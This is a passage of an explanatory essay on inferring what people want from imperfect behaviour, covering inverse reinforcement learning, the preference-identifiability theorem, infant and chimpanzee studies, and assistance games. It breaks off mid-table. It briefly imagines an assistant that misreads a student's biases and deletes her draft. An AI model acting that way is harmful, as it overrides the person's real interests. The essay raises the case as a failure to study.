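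In chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines. The model predicted 44.17% of human moves when it grouped players by rating, compared with 43.77% for the best existing method. The estimated budget increased with the player's strength, the opponent's strength and the time allowed. This is good evidence that a budget can measure how much people think. It provides little evidence about inferring goals, because the model assumed that everyone wanted to win and learned how to value positions before it estimated any budgets.

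In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) infer both people's reward function and how far ahead they plan, which can vary with the situation. This raised the accuracy of predicted actions from 55% to 65% for 52 people crossing a simulated road, and from 63% to 72% for 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. But the learned reward was consistent with the standard method's, so most of the improvement seems to have come from describing how people act rather than from a different account of what they want.

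In other cases, no reward function explains the person's behaviour. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated a driver with limited attention, then searched for the combination of rewards, choice noise and discounting that best explained 100 of the simulated drives, but even the best combination failed to capture the behaviour. The earlier models are also limited to a short list of goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) instead writes each possible intention as a small computer program, and infers the program from a few demonstrations by assuming that a planner with limited resources produced them.

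### Stopping a search and giving up on the goal

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe r and q as measures of persistence, for a planner that may give up after considering any situation. But the planner gives up only on the current search, then acts on the plan it has and searches again later, for as long as the task lasts. The agent that wasted its key never decides that the blue gem isn't worth more effort. Alanqary and colleagues' model inherits this feature, and the agents in the budget-estimating model also keep choosing moves and never abandon the task.

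The agent that settles for the blue star comes closest to the woman with the box. It can't find the way to the orange star, so it takes something it likes less. A designer could treat putting the box down as another exit, worth 0, which the woman takes when her search turns up nothing better. The observer would then expect six correct moves followed by a stop from someone who wants the contents but can't search far enough to find the last eight moves.

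That would still leave out how her desire for the contents affects how long she thinks. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, the budget comes from the same distribution whatever the goal is worth. The budget-estimating model lets the distribution differ between people or groups, but not with the value of the goal. A woman who longs for the contents would think no longer than one who is mildly curious, so an observer could not use her thinking time to infer how much she wants them. The chess results suggest that people do adjust their budgets, because the inferred budgets grew with stronger opponents and longer time limits.

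To connect the two, a model needs a rule for when to stop thinking, a problem called *metareasoning*. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) formalises it as a choice, at every step, between improving the current plan and acting on it, where either option has a drawback. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives a small example in which someone predicts whether a share price will rise or fall. Each bit of deliberation gives a little evidence but reduces the total reward. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1.

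For the puzzle box, the rule can be very simple. Let V be the value of the contents, c the cost to the woman of another minute's thought, and h her chance of finding the sequence in that minute. She continues while

h × V > c

The chance h falls as she fails, because each minute without success makes it more likely that the puzzle is beyond her. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that she can solve it. If she can, she has a 10% chance of finding the sequence in each minute of thought, and if she can't, she will never find it by thinking. After t minutes without success, the probability that she can solve the puzzle has fallen to 0.9ᵗ / (0.9ᵗ + 1). With V = 10 and c = 0.2, a further minute is worth 0.203 to her after 13 minutes and 0.186 after 14, which is less than c, so she quits after 14 minutes. Because h only falls, she can decide when to quit by looking just one minute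 ahead.

| Value of the contents | Chance per minute, if within reach | Initial probability that it is within reach | Cost of a minute | Minutes before she quits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 14 |
| 20 | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 21 |
| 5 | 10% | 50% | 0.2 | 4 |
| 10 | 5% | 50% | 0.2 | 8 |
| 10 | 10% | 25% | 0.2 | 3 |
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 0.4 | 4 |

How long she tries before quitting depends on value, difficulty, confidence and patience together. A woman who gives up after four minutes may want the contents half as much as the woman in the first row, or she may want them just as much but dislike each minute of trying twice as much.

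People may not calculate any of this. *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?* (2023) considers several rules for ending deliberation, including stopping at a "good enough" threshold that people learn from their past performance. Someone who follows this rule would presumably still respond to value and difficulty, but less reliably on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

Wang (2026) provides some evidence about when people stop, from a reanalysis of 4,091 human attempts at 400 visual puzzles (*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*). On the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer on average than failed ones, and the gap was larger on the hardest puzzles. The quickest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the answer grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Wang takes this to fit *selective persistence*, in which some attempts end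 early and others continue at length without success. Language models that reason in text reasoned longer on failed attempts at these puzzles, so they would be a poor guide to when a person will stop.

If everyone followed the rule above with the same numbers, failed attempts would last longer than successful ones, because every success would come before the common stopping point. Wang's result suggests that stopping points vary a good deal between attempts, as they would if people differ in how much they care or in what they expect of themselves. The number of edits may explain part of the difference, since allowing for it roughly halved the difference. The data also don't identify participants or measure how much each wanted to succeed, which is what an observer would most like to know.

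### How a limit can reveal a goal

An observer that knows the other numbers in the first row of the table can work out from her quitting after 14 minutes that the contents are worth between 9.9 and 10.7 to her. If she had seen the solution at once, she would have opened the box whether the contents were worth 5 or 20, and the observer would have learned only that they were worth the effort of the moves. So an observer that correctly models her difficulty with the puzzle learns more about what she wants than it would if she had perfect skill.

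*Human irrationality* shows that this can happen with many kinds of limitation. The researchers simulated people with one bias at a time, such as optimism, short-sightedness or random error, and gave the observer the correct model of each. In small random environments with 64 possible reward functions, seven of the eight biases, when set to the right strength, made behaviour reveal more about the reward than perfectly rational behaviour did. The researchers also prove that in some environments rational behaviour carries no information about the reward, while some irrational behaviour identifies it completely. In these environments the same plan is best under every candidate reward, so a rational person always does the same thing.

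Their driving simulation shows why. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars however much they value speed. A driver who plans three or five steps ahead also merges if they care little about speed, but swerves off the road to overtake if they care a lot. The observer had to choose among four possible sets of preferences. The probability it gave the true set averaged 50% (geometric mean) for drivers who planned three steps ahead and 25%, no better than guessing, for those who planned seven.

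This advantage depends on the observer having a suitable model of the person. When the observer treated people's biases as random error, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. But an approximate model was often enough. An observer that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength usually did much better than one that assumed random error. The people in these tests were all simulated, each with a single bias, and the researchers acknowledge that the full benefit would require a precise model of the person.

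The puzzle box gives a similar result. If the observer assumes that each minute of thought has a 5% chance of success when the true chance is 10%, it infers that the contents are worth about 12 to the woman who quits after 14 minutes. If it assumes 20%, it infers a value between 19 and 24. Both estimates are wrong, but a helper that could open the box at a cost of 1 would do so in either case. The estimate is also proportional to the assumed cost of a minute, so if thinking bothers her twice as much as the observer supposes, the contents are worth twice as much to her as it infers.

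## Telling "cannot" from "does not want"

The earlier example of a thousand boxes showed that two women can make the same choices about identical puzzle boxes for different reasons. Anna values the contents of a box at 10, but her tries succeed only 5% of the time, and she knows it. Beth always succeeds, but the contents are worth only 0.5 to her. Each tries 38% of her boxes.

The observer can use choice sets, beliefs and search budgets to describe Anna, but they don't give it a reason to prefer that description when it sees someone quit. If anything, they add to the ambiguity, because the observer now has several explanations for quitting instead of the single explanation it had when it assumed everyone was fully capable.

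### A complete record of what someone would do

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, considered whether the ambiguity would disappear with enough data. In what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*, the observer has unlimited computing power and the person's complete policy, a table listing what they would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants".

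For someone with a puzzle box, the table would cover boxes of every difficulty and every hint anyone could give. It would also include the person's answers to questions about what they want, but only as more behaviour, without marking which answers are true. Even with this table, Christiano thinks the problem is wide open, and very hard even when the person is making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

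His reason is that machine learning ordinarily improves a model by making it more accurate, but the table is already perfectly accurate. An assistant that followed it would only imitate the person. To do better, the assistant needs to know which entries to treat as mistakes. Leaving a closed box might be a mistake, while making a cup of tea afterwards probably isn't. Christiano considers the model of mistakes the main part of the problem because it determines everything the assistant will do differently from the person.

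He doubts that writing down such a model is any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. Human decisions result from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, so a principled theory of what the brain optimises would most likely identify reproductive success, which is not the goal of someone trying to open a puzzle box. He makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people act roughly rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. But a simple model of error fails on a puzzle box, even though opening one is about as narrow as a task can be. Driving is easy for the observer to interpret because most drivers are good at it.

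### Any goal fits some way of acting

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a formal version of the difficulty. They divide a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner has to account for whatever the person believes and can work out, and also for any physical limit that the observer doesn't know about. A *planner–reward pair* is compatible with a policy π if

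p(R) = π

which means that someone who wanted R and acted by procedure p would do exactly what the person does. As in Christiano's problem, the observer knows the whole policy.

Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. To prove this for any policy π, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R.

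Other planners have a similar effect to the contrived-sounding one that makes a person act the same way whatever she wants. Suppose a woman's whole policy is to put a box down if it is locked and take out its contents if it is open. At least five pairs of planner and goal produce this policy.

| What she wants | How her wants become actions |
|---|---|
| To have the contents | She pursues what she wants, but can't find the moves that open the lid |
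| To put down locked boxes and empty open ones, for their own sake | She takes whichever action she values most at that moment |
| Nothing | She acts this way whatever she wants |
| To avoid putting down locked boxes and emptying open ones | She takes whichever action she values least at that moment |
| Not to have the contents | She pursues the opposite of what she wants, but can't find the moves that open the lid |

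Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair *degenerate* if it is built mechanically from the policy, as when she wants nothing, or wants to do (or to avoid doing) whatever she does. The policy already includes a very easy version of the task, the open box, and this has not ruled out any row. The difference between the rows matters a great deal to a helper, which should open the box for her if she wants the contents and keep the lid shut if she wants not to have them.

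A helper that took all of this seriously would have no safe choice. Suppose the contents of the box could be worth anything from −10 to 10, and the helper opens it with probability q. If the contents are worth 10, the helper loses 10(1 − q) on average by sometimes leaving the box closed. If they are worth −10, it loses 10q on average by sometimes opening it. Whatever q is, one of these average losses is at least 5, half the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take a general form of this bound from earlier work on corrupted rewards.

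IRL has older ambiguities, but an observer can resolve the serious ones by watching an optimal person in enough different environments. New environments don't necessarily help here, because the planner can misbehave in those too. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of a policy is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), where the sum runs over every planner p

and the observer has to supply P(p), the probability of each planner, before it can learn anything about R. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is, without some further premise.

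### Why preferring simple explanations is not enough

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, so scientists usually prefer simple ones. This preference seems to rule out the theory that a woman is pursuing the opposite of what she wants. To test whether it does, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing being measured. Their argument has three steps.

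1. Any compatible pair yields the policy with one short extra instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
2. A program for the policy becomes a program for a degenerate pair with a few more short instructions, such as "return this policy whatever the reward is".
3. So the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

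This problem remains even if the true pair is an elegant summary of her behaviour. If the shortest program for her policy starts from a search budget and a desire for the contents, we can build a degenerate pair by running that program and keeping only the resulting policy.

The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which the basic steps above are short. They also show that counting a program's running time as part of its complexity does not remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the degenerate pairs in the table, but it should still allow mixtures of them.

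However, pairs that are "about as simple" can still have very different prior probabilities. Under the usual weighting, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's prior probability, so a degenerate pair 20 bits longer than the true one would start out about a million times less likely. Simplicity favours the degenerate pairs only if the true pair is much more complex than the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but label this a conjecture. Their main reason is that people disagree about which behaviour counts as irrational. They cite a study in which American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Any particular account of someone's wants and mistakes therefore contains choices that the policy doesn't settle, and these choices make the account longer.

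The pair in which she wants *not* to have the contents needs no such conjecture. It reverses both the planner and the reward function of the true pair, and converting either pair into the other takes about the same small amount of code. A preference for simplicity can therefore hardly distinguish the two, and mistaking someone's goal for its opposite is the worst error a helper can make.

### What an observer may assume about people

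Inferring goals can still be possible under the theorem, but an observer needs some assumptions about people that behaviour alone could never supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. An observer can rule out some planners without insisting that everyone is Boltzmann-rational. For example, assuming that people don't generally pursue the opposite of what they want would remove two rows of the table, and few would object to it.

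Evidence about how someone reaches a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and Bob has been playing this hand very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be romantically interested in Bob, believe from his confidence that he holds the tens, and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. Alice would call in either case, even though the first goal requires her to win the hand and the second requires her to lose it.

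Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head could check whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, but they would need to know which part of the procedure represented the cards, and nobody has labelled the parts of a brain. A more practical test is to see what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would usually work for a human Alice, but point out that interpreting the result already relies on a great many normative assumptions.

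### Learning the biases from data

A designer who doesn't want to guess at people's biases could try to learn the planner from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the danger of guessing with a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. An observer that wrongly blames hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

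Because the impossibility theorem rules out learning the planner without assumptions, Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. This isn't enough, since a person who is excellent at achieving their goals everywhere behaves exactly like a person with the opposite goals who is excellent at avoiding them everywhere. So they also assume either that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, or that the person is close to optimal.

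They tested these ideas on simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. There were six kinds of person: an optimal one, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted one, and one overconfident and one underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each kind also had a noisy version, making twelve in total. The learned planner was a neural network whose structure imitates a standard planning algorithm.

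When the observer was given some of the goals, it learned the planner from 7,000 examples and then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. When it was given none, it first trained the network to copy a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. The score is the share of the maximum possible reward that an assistant would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred goal.

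| How the observer models the person | Average score over the twelve kinds of person |
|---|---|
| Assumes the person is optimal | 67% |
| Assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Learns the planner, with some goals known | 90% |
| Learns the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86% |
| Learns the planner from scratch, with no goals known | 3% |

With either modest assumption, learning the planner beat both fixed models on average. Without either, it was nearly useless, as one would expect from the theorem.

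All of these observers used the neural network, which plans only approximately. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour, the score for an optimal person was 98%, compared with 86% to 89% for the learned planners. They conclude that the network's inaccuracy far outweighed the benefit of learning people's biases. Their detailed results are slightly more favourable to learning. The exact planner outscored the learned ones for every person without noise, including the biased ones, but it scored only about 9% for two of the noisy people and averaged 72% overall. The planner learned with some known goals never scored below 79%.

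It is less clear how well this would work for someone who gives up on a puzzle box. She isn't close to optimal at the task, so the observer would need to have seen her pursue known goals in tasks where she plans the way she does with the box. Shah and colleagues call it a very strong assumption that a person plans the same way across tasks, since people probably have different biases in different tasks. The study also involved no real people.

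### Why good predictions do not settle what someone values

In the same experiments, Shah and colleagues moved the walls in the grids, left the rewards in place, and measured how often each observer predicted the person's next move. For the optimal person, the planner learned from scratch was right 72% of the time, more often than any other, although the rewards it had inferred were almost worthless. The exact planner, which had recovered 98% of the available reward, was right only 26% of the time.

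That figure is low partly because a square often has several equally good moves and the person takes only one. Still, a designer who picked whichever of these models was most accurate on new grids would have picked the one that had learned least about what the person wanted.

Steinhardt and Evans's essay on faulty models of people, which supplied the example of Alice's tedious paper, also describes Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about what smoking does to his health, or he may think he would go back to it whatever happened. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of hypothetical situations, including the one with the treatment. Yet Steinhardt and Evans would expect a good assistant not to offer him cigarettes at random moments. They argue that standard IRL would fail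 to find his true values even with data from an infinite series of random hypothetical scenarios.

One could object that Bob does value smoking and only wishes he didn't. If so, the inference from his behaviour is correct, and an assistant that keeps cigarettes away from him is siding with that wish against his desire to smoke. Steinhardt and Evans deny that this would be paternalism, because the assistant would not be imposing anyone else's values on him. Their reply assumes that the wish is a better guide to Bob's values than the habit. That may well be right, and most people who know an addict would probably agree, but it is a normative assumption of the kind the theorem requires.

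One could justify it by trusting the decisions people make after more thought, expert advice or a trial period. Steinhardt and Evans describe this idea but say it remains difficult to turn into a safe and workable algorithm. It also suits Bob better than someone with a puzzle box. Reflection might lead Bob to admit that cigarettes are harming him, but the person with the box could reflect carefully, conclude correctly that she will never find the sequence, and put the box down as before.

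### How children and chimpanzees tell the difference

Children make some of these distinctions before they can talk about them. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-olds with five objects they had never seen, including a dumbbell that came apart and a box with a button that sounded a buzzer. He divided the children into four groups of ten. One group watched an adult perform the intended act with each object three times. Another watched the adult try and fail three times. With the button, for instance, the adult brought a stick down too far to the left, then too far to the right, then too high. He gave no verbal or facial sign of disappointment. Of the two control groups, one saw no demonstration and the other saw the adult handle the objects without trying to do anything in particular.

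Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

| What the children saw | Average number of intended acts, out of five |
|---|---|
| Successful acts | 3.8 |
| Failed attempts | 4.0 |
| Handling with no apparent aim | 1.0 |
| No demonstration | 1.2 |

Children who had seen only failures did what the adult had apparently been trying to do, about as often and as quickly as children who had seen him succeed. The controls make it unlikely that the objects suggested the acts. In the aimless demonstration, the stick passed over the button, but only one of the ten children then pressed it.

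In a second experiment, 60 children of the same age watched either a woman or a mechanical device try to pull the dumbbell apart. The device's pincers slipped off the ends much as her fingers did. Afterwards, 60% of the children who watched the woman pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the machine. This repeats the earlier finding with a new adult and a larger group, although the first experiment's figure for the dumbbell was 80%. Meltzoff concludes that children this age understand people, but not objects, as having goals. However, children may copy people more readily than machines whether or not the attempt succeeds. The comparison can't rule this out because neither group saw a success.

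Meltzoff's adult always appeared to be trying. In *Unwilling versus unable*, Behne, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) compared an adult who was trying with one who wasn't. A woman handed toys to infants, but sometimes she didn't hand one over. Sometimes she was unwilling, and teased the infant with the toy or played with it herself. Other times she was unable, for example because she accidentally dropped it. Infants of 9, 12 and 18 months showed more impatience, by reaching or looking away, when she was unwilling than when she was unable. Infants of 6 months showed no evidence of treating the two cases differently.

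Chimpanzees respond similarly. Call, Hare and colleagues (2004), in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'*, found that untrained chimpanzees produced more behaviours and left the testing station earlier when a human was unwilling to give them food than when the human was unable to. Other researchers have since tested Tonkean macaques and horses with versions of the same comparison.

It isn't certain that the animals are reasoning about goals. Call and Tomasello (2008) recall their earlier conclusion that nonhuman primates predict what others will do from past experience, without understanding the goals and beliefs behind it. A chimpanzee might have learned only that people who fumble with food usually hand it over eventually. But some evidence didn't fit that conclusion even then, and Tomasello and colleagues (2005), in *Understanding and sharing intentions*, report that some primates understand more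 about intentional action than researchers used to believe. A sceptic about these animals makes the same objection as Steinhardt and Evans, that something can predict behaviour well without representing what anyone wants.

Researchers face the same problem when they interpret an animal's behaviour. Yamamoto (2021), in *"Unwilling" versus "Unable"*, warns against concluding that chimpanzees can't do something because they haven't been seen to do it. He describes social and cultural behaviours that chimpanzees have the cognitive basis for but don't perform in everyday life. The risk here is mistaking a lack of motivation for a lack of ability, the opposite of the mistake at the puzzle box.

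In both conditions the toy or the food failed to arrive, but the infants and chimpanzees could see that an adult who was teasing behaved differently from one who dropped it. An observer that records only outcomes would miss this difference, so it may help to record how a person stops as well as whether they stop. Even then, neither the observer nor a child could distinguish two people whose movements are exactly the same.

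Older observers can also take difficulty into account. The psychologists Julian Jara-Ettinger, Joshua Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz call this skill part of a *naive utility calculus*, in which people assume that others weigh an action's rewards against its drawbacks, such as effort, and that the same action takes more effort for a less competent person. So refusing to do something easy reveals more about a person's motives than refusing something hard.

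### Observations that separate the two explanations

The same reasoning suggests that an observer can tell Anna, who is eager but usually fails, from Beth, who always succeeds but hardly cares, by changing the situation and seeing whose behaviour changes. The figures below use the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and assume that each woman still plans the same way and values the contents as much as before. The theorem shows that some such assumption is unavoidable, because any result could be explained by a planner that worked differently for every box.

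| What changes or what the observer records | Anna | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Tries 38% of boxes | Tries 38% of boxes |
| The box is easier, so that Anna's tries succeed half the time | Tries 98% | Tries 38% |
| A try no longer subtracts anything | Tries 62% | Tries 62% |
| The box also contains something worth 10 | Tries 50% | Tries over 99.9% |
| The observer records whether tries succeed | 95% of tries fail | No tries fail |
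| A screwdriver will certainly force the lid, but using it subtracts 3 | Uses it 99.9% of the time, if the alternative is quitting | Uses it 8% of the time |

An observer that starts with even odds that a woman is Anna should raise the probability to 72% if she tries one easier box and lower it to about 3% if she leaves the box alone. Leaving it alone is therefore much stronger evidence than trying it. But this holds only if she knows that the box is easier. If Anna still believes she has a 5% chance of success, she will usually leave the easier boxes alone too, like the discouraged woman, and the observer will wrongly conclude that she doesn't care.

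**Changed effort and rewards.** Making a try effortless doesn't help distinguish the two women, because a try is worth 0.5 to each of them before effort is subtracted, and any change in effort affects both equally. Adding a known prize works much better, because only Beth can be sure of getting it.

Changing how much a person loses by continuing is more useful when the observer is unsure how impatient the person is. Under the rule for stopping a search, a woman who values the contents at 10 and loses 0.2 per minute of thought quits after 14 minutes, and so does one who values them at 5 and loses 0.1. If each extra minute also makes them miss something worth 0.1, the first quits after 9 minutes and the second after 4. The observer has to know what the added prize or penalty is worth to the person, on the same scale as the other values. Using money, the obvious choice, doesn't remove this requirement,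 because a pound is worth more to some people than to others.

**Repeated tries.** A single failure shows that the woman isn't Beth, and if she keeps trying after she fails, that is evidence that she wants to succeed, as the earlier calculation of failed tries showed. Variation among the tries can also help. Meltzoff's adult missed the button in three different directions, and the button was the only thing his three movements had in common. These inferences assume that the attempts are sincere, but Meltzoff's adult could have pressed the button whenever he liked and was acting out failure because the experiment required it. The children therefore drew a sensible but false conclusion about his goal.

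**Workarounds.** Someone who fetches a screwdriver has given up on the panels but still wants the contents. Starting from even odds, seeing her use it raises the probability that she is Anna to 93%. It also makes it less likely that she only enjoys fiddling with boxes, because a person who likes puzzles has little reason to force one open.

If she doesn't fetch it, the observer should be slower to draw a conclusion. The 99.9% in the table depends on the assumption that Anna has thought of the screwdriver, doesn't mind damaging the box and is able to use the tool. She may not have thought of it, like the traveller in Cundy and Filan's example who doesn't think of borrowing a bicycle. And if her attempts fail because she has arthritis, she may leave the screwdriver in the drawer for the same reason she left the panels alone.

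## What an offer of help shows

The woman with the puzzle box may not think of forcing the lid with a screwdriver, but a helper can give her an equally sure way in by offering to open the box for her. Suppose she has just quit once, and an observer that knows her tries succeed 5% of the time puts the probability that she wants the contents at 46%. The helper then makes its offer. Accepting subtracts 1 from her reward, the same as a try, but the lid is certain to open.

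If she wants the contents, accepting is worth 9 to her, and if she doesn't, it is worth −1. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives

P(accept | wants) = 1 / (1 + e⁻⁹) ≈ 0.9999

P(accept | does not want) = 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.27

If she accepts the offer, the probability that she wants the contents rises from 46% to about 76%, because accepting multiplies the initial odds of 0.851 by 0.9999 / 0.269, or 3.72. If she declines, the probability falls to about 0.01%, because declining multiplies the initial odds by 0.00012 / 0.731.

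### Why the answer is informative

Her desire for the contents can affect her choice only to the extent that the choice might get them for her. When an attempt has a 5% chance of success, it is worth only half a point more to a woman who wants the contents than to one who doesn't, so the two women behave almost alike. When success is certain, the difference is 10 points. Help that improves her chances without guaranteeing success produces a difference between those two values.

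| Chance of success with the help | Probability that she wants the contents, if she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the help is useless) | 54% | 42% |
| 20% | 70% | 24% |
| 50% | 76% | 2% |
| 100% | 76% | 0.01% |

As the help improves, a refusal becomes more informative, but an acceptance never raises the probability that the woman wants the contents above 76%, because a woman with no use for them still accepts 27% of the time. The helper can learn more from a yes by making the help less convenient. If accepting reduced her utility by 3 instead of 1, a yes would raise the probability to 95% and a no would still cut it to 0.08%, but a woman who wants the contents would then lose 3 in utility to get them. If the helper instead repeated the original offer with a second identical box and she accepted again, the probability would reach 92%.

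These figures assume she believes the help will work. If she thinks the lid is glued shut and the helper has no better chance of opening it than she does, the first row of the table applies, even if the helper could open the box easily.

An offer is also better for her than opening the box unasked. At 46%, opening it unasked is worth 3.6 on average, because she loses the 1 whether or not she wants the contents. Offering is worth 4.0, because a woman who doesn't want them usually says no.

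### A belief that prevents its own correction

After she quits, the fully capable model gives only a 0.02% probability that she wants the contents. At that probability, an offer is worth about −0.27 to her on average, mainly because she might accept by mistake when she doesn't want them. Offering is worthwhile only if the probability is above 2.9%, so the machine stays silent. The model also assumes she could open the box herself for the same 1 point, which is another reason not to offer.

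Her answer to an offer of help would correct the machine, but the machine never offers. Each time she leaves another identical box closed, the machine's odds that she wants the contents fall by a further factor of about 6,000. A designer checking the machine's predictions would find little cause for alarm, because it correctly predicts that she will leave most boxes alone.

A single offer wouldn't correct the mistake. After one acceptance, the machine's estimate of the probability that the woman wants the contents would be 0.06%. It would take four acceptances in a row to pass 2.9% and seven to pass 50%. But a woman who wants the contents would have a 99.9% chance of accepting all seven offers, so the mistake would not last long if the machine kept offering.

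A machine that plans ahead might offer help anyway. Suppose it offers help with every box until she first says no. This policy loses her about 0.37 points on average if she is uninterested, however many boxes there are, and gains her nearly 9 points per box if she wants the contents. Even if the machine thinks there is only a 0.02% chance that she wants them, the policy is worth trying if it expects about 250 boxes. The error therefore persists in machines that judge each offer by its immediate value, in machines that are certain she doesn't want the contents, and wherever the same opportunity won't come up hundreds of times, which is the case for most of what people need help with.

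Showing people what the machine has inferred may solve this problem faster. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) found, in experiments where a robot shared control with a person, that when the robot communicated its inference, people were more likely to intervene if it had inferred the wrong task and more likely to give up control if it had inferred the right one. The researchers changed the robot's model of people to account for this. If a machine shows the woman it has inferred that she doesn't care about the box, and she doesn't correct it, her silence is better evidence than it would be if she didn't know what the machine had inferred.

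### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and a machine share the person's reward function, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). Here s is the state, aᴴ and aᴿ are the actions of the person and the machine, and θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the machine has only a prior over it. At each step, both see the state and act, then see each other's action and receive the same reward.

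The machine doesn't adopt the person's wants as its own. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should get them coffee, not want coffee itself. It can also act before it has finished learning. A machine that first settled on an estimate of the woman's goal would have to decide whether to open the box based on a probability of 46%. In an assistance game, it can offer to help and then act on her answer.

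The person can also act in a way that teaches the robot what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, the person would do best alone by making two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that starts with every θ equally likely, and assumes the person is acting as if no robot existed, would infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person instead made one of each, worth 1.00, the robot would infer that they value the two about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. The person would lose 0.04 on their own items and gain 3.2 on the robot's.

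So people who know that a machine is learning from them have a reason not to behave as IRL assumes, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tell designers to expect this. For the woman with the box, trying has a value of −0.5 on its own, but it would be well worth doing if it brought a helper.

### What the best solution asks of the person

The game can represent some of her limits. The person and the machine have separate sets of actions, and in the office example the robot can produce far more than the person can. A designer could give the woman a 5% chance of success and the machine a 100% chance.

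The *optimal* solution to the game requires much more of her. It is the pair of policies that does best if the two players can coordinate perfectly before the person learns θ. She has to know what she wants, know how the world works, and choose each action with regard to what the machine will infer from it. Someone who can't find fourteen moves in a puzzle box is unlikely to manage this.

Coordinating with the machine is difficult even for a person who could do the calculation. The two might agree that putting the box down means "please open it" or that it means "I don't want it", and either convention works if both follow it. But if she follows the first and the machine follows the second, it will withhold help when she wants it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this problem for later work.

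They show that an optimal pair is easier to compute than in cooperative games generally, because the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't is θ. But according to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), finding the best joint strategy is still intractable in general, even when the players have the same interests. In that paper, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues instead let the two players learn by playing repeatedly. They give the first algorithms guaranteed to learn efficiently in such games, measured by how far the players fall short of the best joint policies in hindsight. The players no longer have to agree on everything beforehand, but the person still observes information that the machine doesn't.

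Another approach is to drop the assumption that the person acts optimally. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) shows that once the designer fixes a rule for how the person behaves, finding the machine's best policy becomes a problem with one decision-maker, from whom the person's goal is hidden. The rule need not describe a rational person. It could describe someone who thinks the box is glued shut, or who stops searching after fourteen minutes.

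The puzzle-box calculation is a small assistance game, and the machine's best first move is to offer help. But if the designer assumes that the person acts as a fully capable person would, the best move is to leave her alone. Solving an assistance game gives the machine a way to act well while it is uncertain about θ, but somebody still has to supply the model of the person through which the machine gets its evidence about θ.

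### An assistant trained on people's actual play

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in a building game like Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier work on assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant predicts the plan and the person's next actions with a neural network, then uses those predictions to search possible sequences of moves.

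To model the person, the researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people. An experienced player helped in half of the sessions. The researchers compared several models built from these recordings with others that only maximise reward. The table shows the share of a house that each model completed when building alone.

| Builder | After 3 minutes | After 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
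|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 25% | 42% | 80% | 95% |
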